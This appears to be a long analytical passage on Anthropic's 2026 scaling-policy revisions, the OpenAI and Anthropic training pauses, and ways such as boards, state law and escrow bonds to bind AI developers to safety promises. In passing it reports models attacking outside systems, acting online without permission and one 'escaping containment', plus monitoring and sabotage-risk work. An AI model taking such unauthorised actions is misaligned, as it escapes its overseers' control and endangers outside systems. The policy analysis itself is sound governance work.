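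The next threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, to avoid relying on that judgement alone. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with one that did not include this threshold.

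### What Anthropic removed and what it added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, omits that sentence. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but dropped the promise to have stronger ones before training or releasing more capable models.

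The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even people backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, and the chance that the model itself has dangerous goals. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, more testing and published reports, but it does not promise to wait until it can make that argument.

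Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of publication. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an in-house method of finding ways around its safeguards that would match everything outsiders had found through its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it did so in October 2026, almost three months early. Another goal, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), is to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development. Goals like these can improve safety, but missing one doesn't stop development.

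Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. The company must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as risky. The chief executive and the official in charge of the RSP approve each report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

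Appendix A contains what remains of the promise to stop and makes it depend on competitors. Two of the appendix's three commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
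| It is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Its competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
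| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Gan's model supports the promise to delay when ahead, because in it a leader that uses its lead for safety research removes much of the danger. But Anthropic has to establish that no rival is close, and rivals have strong reasons to hide how close they are. The promise to match careful competitors is the second mover's promise Schelling described, and one secretive or careless company is enough to cancel it. Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the change, being level with a rival that takes few precautions. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

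### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic has since amended the policy four times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. Anthropic called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Every company has that freedom, so the new wording gives outsiders nothing to hold Anthropic to. Version 3.2 made a more useful change by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and requiring the Trust's approval of the reviewers.

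Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research twice. In version 3.1, it would count the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress was twice as fast as expected without AI's help. Doubling the rate is a demanding standard because the gains multiply. If compute grows threefold and algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, total progress is ninefold, and twice that rate would mean 81-fold progress (9 × 9) in a year.

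Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, makes the threshold harder to meet by also requiring progress to be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace but AI's help brought it back up, that could have met the test in April but would not in July. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady pace isn't a sign of this. Version 3.4 also allows Anthropic to restrict completely unredacted Risk Reports to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to them. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December 2026.

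In a November filing for its share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met the test for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported this as the activation of part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Before February, such a finding would have obliged Anthropic to have stronger safeguards ready or pause, unless it used the escape clause. The RSP now requires a delay only if one of the conditions in Appendix A holds. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off the training by at least six weeks, though no pledge required it to.

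### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argues that ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could put in place alone had together made the old design unworkable. In 2023, it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and rivals, and that governments would be helping by the time the safeguards became too hard for one company. Instead, its models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them, and the US government turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

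Anthropic could have nominally kept the pledge by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund add another reason from Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold would burden the company heavily or even require a pause, so it had an incentive not to do so. Any pledge has this flaw if its author also decides when it applies, although letting someone else decide would fix it too.

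Ambiguity weakens a pledge because nobody can be sure when it applies, but Anthropic showed that it could manage this. When it was unsure whether its models had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, it put the safeguards in place as a precaution. As for the unfavourable political environment, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Zvi quotes, replied that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it in such conditions.

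The argument about impossible safeguards is incomplete. Anthropic may be unable to protect its weights against the most capable states without help, but the pledge required it to stop if it couldn't, and a company can always stop. Rivals would then overtake it, so the argument about safeguards depends on the argument that a lone pause makes the world less safe.

Williams and Freund accept that argument but write that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. Amodei has since called publicly for a slower pace and proposed principles for legislation, which partly answers their criticism. As of February, though, he had recently called slowing down untenable.

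### Was it a broken promise?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made "any kind of U-turn". That is defensible on a strict reading. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the RSP, and when it dropped the pledge, it wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause alone while careless rivals raced ahead.

Anthropic's staff had described the promise as much firmer than that. When a critic complained that the RSP didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. He set up a prediction market on whether the RSP would ever force a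 pause, and by April 2026 the market probability was near zero.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, concedes much of this. He thinks version 3.0 is the better policy, but he says that much of the 2023 text and many staff statements, including some of his own, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He calls this "pretty poor judgement". He also says that staff had been able to follow discussion of something like version 3.0 since January 2025. Outsiders therefore went on relying for more than a year on a pledge that people inside the company were already thinking of replacing.

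This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, and we can name some of the earlier decisions that the pledge may have influenced. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Anthropic used the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas agrees that the RSP played some part in recruitment but disputes the point about regulation, because Anthropic meant its voluntary policy to make similar laws more likely. He is partly right, since laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks. But Anthropic doesn't claim that these laws also include the duty to pause.

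Williams and Freund offer the best defence of the change. They think Anthropic could keep the pledge and actually pause, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, because a company that planned to use the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they saw the change as a smaller loss than other critics did. Zvi thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise, but insists that it should face consequences for having made it. Habryka similarly says the 2023 policy was unworkable, so Anthropic was wrong to publish it and right to abandon it.

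This is a persuasive defence of Anthropic's choice in February 2026. Keeping an empty pledge would have continued to mislead people, and rivals and regulators are better off knowing the truth. But honesty about a withdrawn promise doesn't make the next one more believable. Zvi now treats everything in the RSP as a statement of intent, and objects when Anthropic's staff call any of it a commitment.

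Williams and Freund also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They doubt admitting to high risk in a Risk Report would get as much attention as a pause, which would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They also worry other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fears that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

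Nine months later, in November 2026, the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, Techkoll reports. The institute's statement was headed "Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement". Tegmark had mocked the company earlier in the year for going back on its safety promises.

The statement is aimed at the race to self-improving AI, so it adds little evidence on whether Anthropic broke its promise. But it came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and could no longer respond by citing a pledge to pause.

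### The 2023 pledge against the four tests

Anthropic's pledge to pause was specific enough for the near future. The company had described its ASL-3 safeguards in detail, which led it to develop new filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Beyond ASL-3, where a pause was most likely, the pledge was too vague to break, because Anthropic had promised to stop if it lacked safeguards that it had not yet defined.

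Anthropic's promise did worse on visibility, because Anthropic chose the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. Outsiders could see that it had released a model, but not whether the model had crossed a threshold during training. By February 2026, Anthropic itself found this hard to judge.

The only penalty Anthropic faced for breaking its pledge to pause was damage to its reputation. Zvi argues that anger at a broken pledge was the enforcement mechanism, and he objects to Karnofsky's treating that anger as a reason to stop making hard commitments. The prospect of it may have helped to get the ASL-3 safeguards built, but it was not enough to make Anthropic keep the pledge once the company came to believe that doing so could leave it unable to compete.

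The pledge's clearest failing was that Anthropic's board could change the RSP without the agreement of anyone outside the company, so Anthropic never had to breach the pledge or invoke the escape clause. According to Zvi, the board approved version 3.0 only shortly before publication. Williams and Freund suggest firmer promises that Anthropic could still make alone, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a very capable model. Outsiders could check these more easily, but the board could amend them in the same way.

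## What do the training pauses of 2026 show?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their frontier training twice. Anthropic had already withdrawn its pledge to pause, and neither company described its pauses as keeping a promise. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which the companies' models attacked outside systems or acted on the internet without permission.

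### OpenAI's two halts

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company began its first slowdown by shutting off frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume once it judged that work safe. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it secured its training environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, with no start date. Smaller training runs continued, and the announcement mentions no halt to pretraining.

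Besides the incidents, OpenAI cited early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It let the parts of Astra's training that met the strictest security requirements continue and kept the rest paused. Of the year's halts, this one came closest to putting an if-then commitment into practice. But OpenAI itself had written the condition, graded the model and decided which safeguards were enough.

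The halt did not keep Astra from customers for long. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites Altman as saying that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. By 11 September Astra was on sale. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Astra was so popular that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing capacity.

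The second halt lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. This halt was public before it ended, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* is dated 27 September. OpenAI said it would resume only after adding safety measures. On 23 October, three weeks after the restart, it confirmed in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had done so. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the main change was to bar internet access during frontier training.

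Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, an AI safety group, after the July incident, and that METR agreed to review what had happened. But investigating what a model did in July doesn't verify that a training run was idle in August, and OpenAI's August announcement doesn't name anyone who checked that.

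### Anthropic's pause and its delay

Anthropic disclosed its first pause at the start of September. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the work had already resumed under new safeguards. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who many believe is an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the two companies' pauses but hoped they would act "proactively" next time, before losing control of anything.

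Anthropic's second slowdown fits that description better. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Constantin reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

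The delay applies only to pretraining, so Anthropic can keep improving models it has already pretrained. It is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, which has delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others are now following, including several of the most senior people in capabilities research. These transfers may be the most persuasive part of the announcement, because a company can restart a training run in a day but would need longer to reassemble teams whose leaders have moved to other work.

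Anthropic also has embedded evaluators from METR, who have nearly the same access as an employee and should be able to see whether the run has started. Outsiders therefore have a better chance of confirming this delay than they had with any of the earlier halts.

### A wait before a model helps build its successor

On the same day, Amodei announced a rule meant to slow recursive self-improvement. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait may get longer. He also wants Congress to require a wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days.

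Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the company loses less than the full period. If the new model would make research $g$ times as fast as the old one did, a wait of $w$ days costs

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right)$$

days of progress at the new speed. Suppose the new model would make research 25% faster. A 14-day wait then costs 2.8 days, and a 90-day wait costs 18. If the new model would make research four times as fast, the costs rise to 10.5 and 67.5 days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI gives research a modest push, and more effect as self-improvement takes off.

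The wait also limits how often the cycle can repeat. If each model has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows up to 26 generations a year, far more than any company produces now. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six, which could be a constraint if AI made the rest of the work very fast.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly small. He had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises the 50 to 85 and says the driver needs to stop. As an optimistic case, he supposes that self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would total at most 84 days, while six waits of the length Amodei wants in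 law would total 12 to 18 months.

Häggström is right about the size of the offer, but Amodei will accept a wait four to six times as long if his competitors have to accept it too, which is what the race argument predicts.

The voluntary rule also leaves Anthropic to decide which models advance the frontier, when a model's training has ended, and which research counts as improving capabilities. The last decision is hard to make even in good faith, because some research, such as work on better tools for finding flaws in a model, can make the model both safer and more useful.

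### What the halts cost

Both companies gave something up. OpenAI wrote that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. It was also under pressure from investors. Its revenue had grown by 18% between the first and second quarters, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and 刘 reports that shareholders were disappointed that OpenAI was growing much more slowly than Anthropic.

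Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is reasonable, but Anthropic could probably pause that long without falling behind. In Gan's model, a company with a two-month lead can stop for between 2.3 and 4 months before its closest rival catches up. METR had also just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic is still making progress, but even a company that made none for six weeks would, at double speed, be back on its old schedule six weeks after restarting.

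The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The company had raised $81 billion in a share sale 11 days earlier, so the announcement put none of that money at risk. One day's trading is weak evidence of what moved the price, but the rise does count against the idea that shareholders will always penalize a developer for caution.

It also makes the delay less useful as a signal. An action is evidence that a developer is careful only to the extent that a careless developer would be less likely to take it. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful one would announce a delay like this 80% of the time. If a careless one would do so only 10% of the time, the announcement should raise the observer's confidence that the developer is careful from 50% to 89%. If a careless one would do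 so half the time, because the delay is short and popular, that confidence should rise only to 62%.

### Could the halts have had other causes?

Sceptics have suggested several motives for the halts other than safety. Chinese internet users quoted by 刘 called OpenAI's security checks a black box and wondered whether laboratories would start citing safety whenever a training run went badly. The experts in BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*, a Russian report on the September halt, doubted that OpenAI would give its rivals time and suspected a public relations move. OpenAI's shortage of computing capacity is another possible motive, since chips that are not training models can serve paying customers. There is no direct evidence that this shortage caused either halt, but outsiders can't rule it out.

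Anthropic's delay prompted similar doubts. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Archimedes asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was about to use its computing power for the later stages anyway. Jacob Young answered that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were false.

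That reply works for part of the claim. Many employees would notice if Anthropic began a huge pretraining run in December, but far fewer would know whether it had been ready to begin in November. The delay is a sacrifice only if Anthropic was ready then. Schelling's aid agency had the same problem, because nobody knew the base figures it claimed to depart from. Anthropic could partly solve this by giving its evaluators the training schedule in advance and letting them publish any change to it.

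A better answer to Archimedes is that an ordinary gap between training runs wouldn't explain why Anthropic moved its senior capabilities researchers or held back releases. In the same discussion, RogerDearnaley also points out that a sincere company might choose modest steps. If it thinks things will go well 80% of the time when it builds powerful AI and 60% when a rival does, it has a reason to slow down a little but not to leave the race. On this view, a small delay is poor evidence of bad faith.

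*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that is to its disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act. The halts of 2026 include examples of the first and the last. Both companies would have found it hard to carry on as normal after the summer's incidents. Anthropic had more choice in November, so of the four halts, that delay is the best evidence of what a developer will do when nobody is making it stop.

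### Restraint is not commitment

The halts weaken the excuse that competition makes any pause impossible, because companies in a close race have now stopped important work, lost time and survived. OpenAI has also made pausing part of its routine. When its monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they don't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

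But a past pause, while evidence about a developer's character, doesn't bind its next decision. A company that paused for six weeks has shown that it would pause that long under its present leaders and with its rivals where they were at the time. The next pause might have to last a year, or begin when a competitor is about to overtake the company. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

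Past behaviour may be the least reliable guide to what a developer will do when a pause would matter most. The commenter Afterimage trusts Anthropic not to fake a delay now, because doing so would lose the company a lot of trust for very little gain, but makes an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. By then a developer might expect to gain so much that it would no longer need anyone's trust.

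Neither company has promised to stop in that situation. On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI should become, but OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei still considers stopping "infeasible and undesirable", but says that if Anthropic no longer believed it could build AI safely, "we would stop". He may well mean it, but the condition is a belief held by the company's leaders, so nobody outside the company could tell that it had been met unless those leaders said so.

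Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, asked in September for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic's delay is a small step towards that, because it lasts until a set date. If the company starts pretraining in December, it will have broken its commitment, and its evaluators should be able to tell. But from January, it can start whenever it decides that its own safeguards are good enough.

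## What could bind a developer to its word?

A developer needs a commitment device to be bound by more than its own judgement. A commitment device is an arrangement that makes breaking a promise either harmful to the developer or impossible. A single company's options range from changing who appoints its board to getting rid of its chips.

### Paying now or paying later

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a country's leaders can show they mean what they say. They can sink costs by paying at once for something like mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making sure they will be worse off later if they go back on their word.

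Anthropic's six-week delay is a sunk cost, since the company can't get the weeks back whatever it does next. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a public commitment to test AI models as an example of tying hands. A developer that makes this commitment hurts its reputation only if it skips the tests and someone finds out.

Tying its hands changes a developer's later incentives, but sinking costs does not. Suppose the developer would gain $G$ by breaking its promise. If it has already sunk a cost $c$, it ends up with $G-c$ if it breaks the promise and $-c$ if it keeps it, so breaking it is still better by $G$. If it would instead lose $F$ for breaking the promise, its net gain from breaking it is $G-F$, so it does better to keep the promise when $F > G$. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with distinguishing commitment, which comes from tying hands,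 from signalling, which comes from sinking costs.

A sunk cost can still show that a developer is honest, provided a dishonest one wouldn't pay it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that this works when the prize is very large. They ask how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but the same reasoning applies to companies. Let other people's trust be worth $V_h$ to an honest developer and $V_d$ to a dishonest one. A sunk cost $c$ distinguishes the two only if $V_d < c \le V_h$. But the dishonest developer gets everything the honest one gets from being trusted, plus the prize it wins by later breaking its word, so $V_d$ is greater than $V_h$ and no such cost exists.

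This assumes that a delay hurts both equally. It may hurt a developer more if that developer is set on winning, which is a reason to give Anthropic's delay some weight.

Some actions both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money immediately and also improves a country's chances in a war. Countries can bluff in his model, unlike in Fearon's. Anthropic's announcement did both too, because it also set a public date that the company would be embarrassed to break.

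### Boards, trusts and foundations

Patell and Guest give two reasons why such embarrassment may not be enough. A penalty that looks large today could look trivial to whoever has powerful AI, and the people who made the promise may leave or change their minds. Corporate structure can help guard against changes of mind by giving people other than the current managers a say.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI".

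A duty to balance profit against other interests is too vague to break. Under Delaware law, which governs the company, only shareholders can sue over it, and the courts will accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it. Directors could defend building the next model as easily as stopping. The duty still helps a board that already wants to pause, because shareholders would struggle to sue it for giving up profit.

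The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger check. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they generally elect and can remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. If the trustees wanted the company to pause development, they could appoint directors who would order it to. But the founders and employees, whose work a pause would stop, can together overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single Class F share, and other employees have Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters.

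Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it seems more focused on good governance than on AI safety. Its main power is over who sits on the board. That power could help enforce a promise to stop, but Anthropic would still have to write the promise.

OpenAI's arrangement gives public officials some say. In its October 2025 restructuring, the business became a public benefit corporation too, and the nonprofit that had controlled it became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received a stake of about 26% and the power to appoint the company's directors. Its safety committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allow it. OpenAI agreed, to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, that the company's directors would consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security. It also has to notify Delaware's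 attorney general before making significant changes to its governance, so these terms would be harder for OpenAI to rewrite than the RSP was for Anthropic.

The OpenAI Foundation has limited independence from the company. When OpenAI's restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The foundation's stake in OpenAI, then worth about $130 billion, was meant to fund its charitable work. If a halt had cut OpenAI's value in half, the foundation would have lost about $65 billion. Anthropic's trustees don't face this conflict of interest.

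### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The formal rules of OpenAI's earlier structure looked strong. A nonprofit board controlled the business and owed its duty to the mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. OpenAI announced Altman's return five days after the board removed him, and three of the four directors who had voted against him gave up their seats.

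OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman, and no court took that power away. The board reinstated him because it could not run the company without the staff, who could have continued the same work at Microsoft.

Altman's firing was an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a developer from building. The directors fired him over doubts about his honesty, not over a dangerous model, and they explained so little that employees had no reason to side with them. A board that halted a training run and published clear evidence of danger might keep many more of its staff. But OpenAI's employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and a long pause would threaten the same kind of windfall. A board should expect a similar revolt unless it has won over much of the staff beforehand.

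### What changes when the public can buy shares

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, but the buyers got little control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of stock, only one of them for sale. Shareholders who oppose a pause can't outvote the founders.

Shareholders can sell their stock, though, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) says the company will probably spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. A pause would require even more patience. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that the public benefit duty alone could lead some investors to discount the stock. ABC News'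 *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) suggests that the pressure for profits would test the company's commitment to that duty.

The filing also gives investors reason to expect Anthropic to build advanced AI. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI speed up its own research, and the company warns that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Anthropic offers to host embedded evaluators unilaterally but treats other kinds of pacing as something for the whole industry. But a month later it delayed pretraining unilaterally, which fits Mowshowitz's view that the company played down in the filing what it would give up for safety.

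A stock market listing gives outsiders two new legal tools. First, a listed company risks lawsuits if it misleads investors, so it would be dangerous for Anthropic to announce a halt and secretly keep training. Anthropic could still announce that it had changed its mind, since that would mislead nobody. Second, Delaware law makes it easier to sue a listed company over the balancing duty, because shareholders need only $2 million of stock instead of 2% of the company. A charity could afford that much stock, but courts would still defer to directors.

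### A law that holds developers to their own policies

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turns a developer's published safety policy into a legal duty. It applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it.

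The state's attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't comply, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the company took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

A developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval, though if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore drop a promise to pause and then lawfully train the model it had promised not to build. SB 53 also doesn't require a framework to include such a promise. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, so breaking the RSP wouldn't necessarily break the law.

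SB 53 does more to expose a breach than to punish it. It requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and it prohibits materially false statements about such risks. It also prohibits developers from retaliating against employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger to the authorities.

Legislators could make the law more binding without writing the safety rules themselves. They could require a one-year delay before any change that loosens a developer's framework takes effect. The developer could still correct its mistakes, but it couldn't drop a promise as soon as it became inconvenient. The fine would also have to be far larger, perhaps a share of revenue.

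### How large a bond would have to be

A developer could use a contract to set a much larger penalty for itself. It would place money in escrow with a third party, which would return the money if the developer kept its promise and give it to someone else if it didn't. The third party has to hold the money from the start, because a developer that had spent all its money couldn't pay the penalty later.

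Let $G$ be the gain from breaking the promise, $F$ the sum at stake, and $p$ the chance that someone detects the breach and the developer loses the money. Breaking the promise is worth $G - pF$ on average, compared with zero for keeping it. A developer that cares only about money will keep its promise when

$$pF \ge G, \qquad\text{or}\qquad F \ge \frac{G}{p}.$$

If the developer would gain $50 billion and the chance of detection is 50%, the bond must be at least $100 billion.

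The condition assumes that the developer keeps the gain even if someone catches it. If inspectors can stop the training run in time, the developer gains only when it escapes, so the condition becomes $pF \ge (1-p)G$. For a gain of 50 billion dollars, the two conditions give these bonds:

| Chance of detection | Bond if detection comes too late | Bond if detection comes in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 billion | 450 billion |
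| 50% | 100 billion | 50 billion |
| 90% | 56 billion | 6 billion |

Reliable early detection could make a bond affordable, but a bond can't make up for poor detection. In Gan's model of agreements between states, the benefits of cooperation take the place of the bond. A country complies if its chance of escaping timely detection, multiplied by its gain from a breakout, is no greater than its gain from cooperating. A company that stops alone has no such agreement to lose, so the whole penalty has to come from losing its bond and damaging its reputation.

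Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, so it could have posted $100 billion. Locking up about three quarters of its money would have left it less to spend on compute, which would have made its promise more believable but also made the company unlikely to agree.

The recipient of the forfeited money might be able to undo the bond. If a single charity could release the developer from its promise, the two could split the gain from breaking it, as could happen with the house-buyer's bet. A fund with many beneficiaries and no power to waive the forfeit would be harder to buy off. Lawyers would also have to design the arrangement carefully, because American courts generally won't enforce a contract penalty that far exceeds the other side's loss.

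Patell and Guest raise three other difficulties with escrow. If the money comes back on a fixed date, a dishonest party can wait for that date and then go ahead. A state with powerful AI might take the money back by force, though a company would find this harder. And nobody knows how much money would have to be held for escrow to work.

Forfeiting shares would partly solve the problem of size, because the penalty would grow with the prize. Suppose the company is worth $V$, breaking the promise would raise its value to $V+G$, and the owners lose a fraction $f$ of their shares if someone detects the breach. They do better by keeping the promise when

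$$pf(V+G) \ge G.$$

For a company worth $1 trillion, with the same $50 billion gain and 50% chance of detection, the penalty for being caught would have to be about 9.5% of the owners' shares. If breaking the promise would double the company's value, the penalty would have to be all of their shares, and for any larger gain even that would not be enough.

### Promising only what a developer can deliver

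A bond also needs a trigger that the developer controls. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can guarantee both that a laboratory's monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that its progress will fall no more than 12 months behind schedule. Gan assumes that the regulator can measure the risk and enforce its rules.

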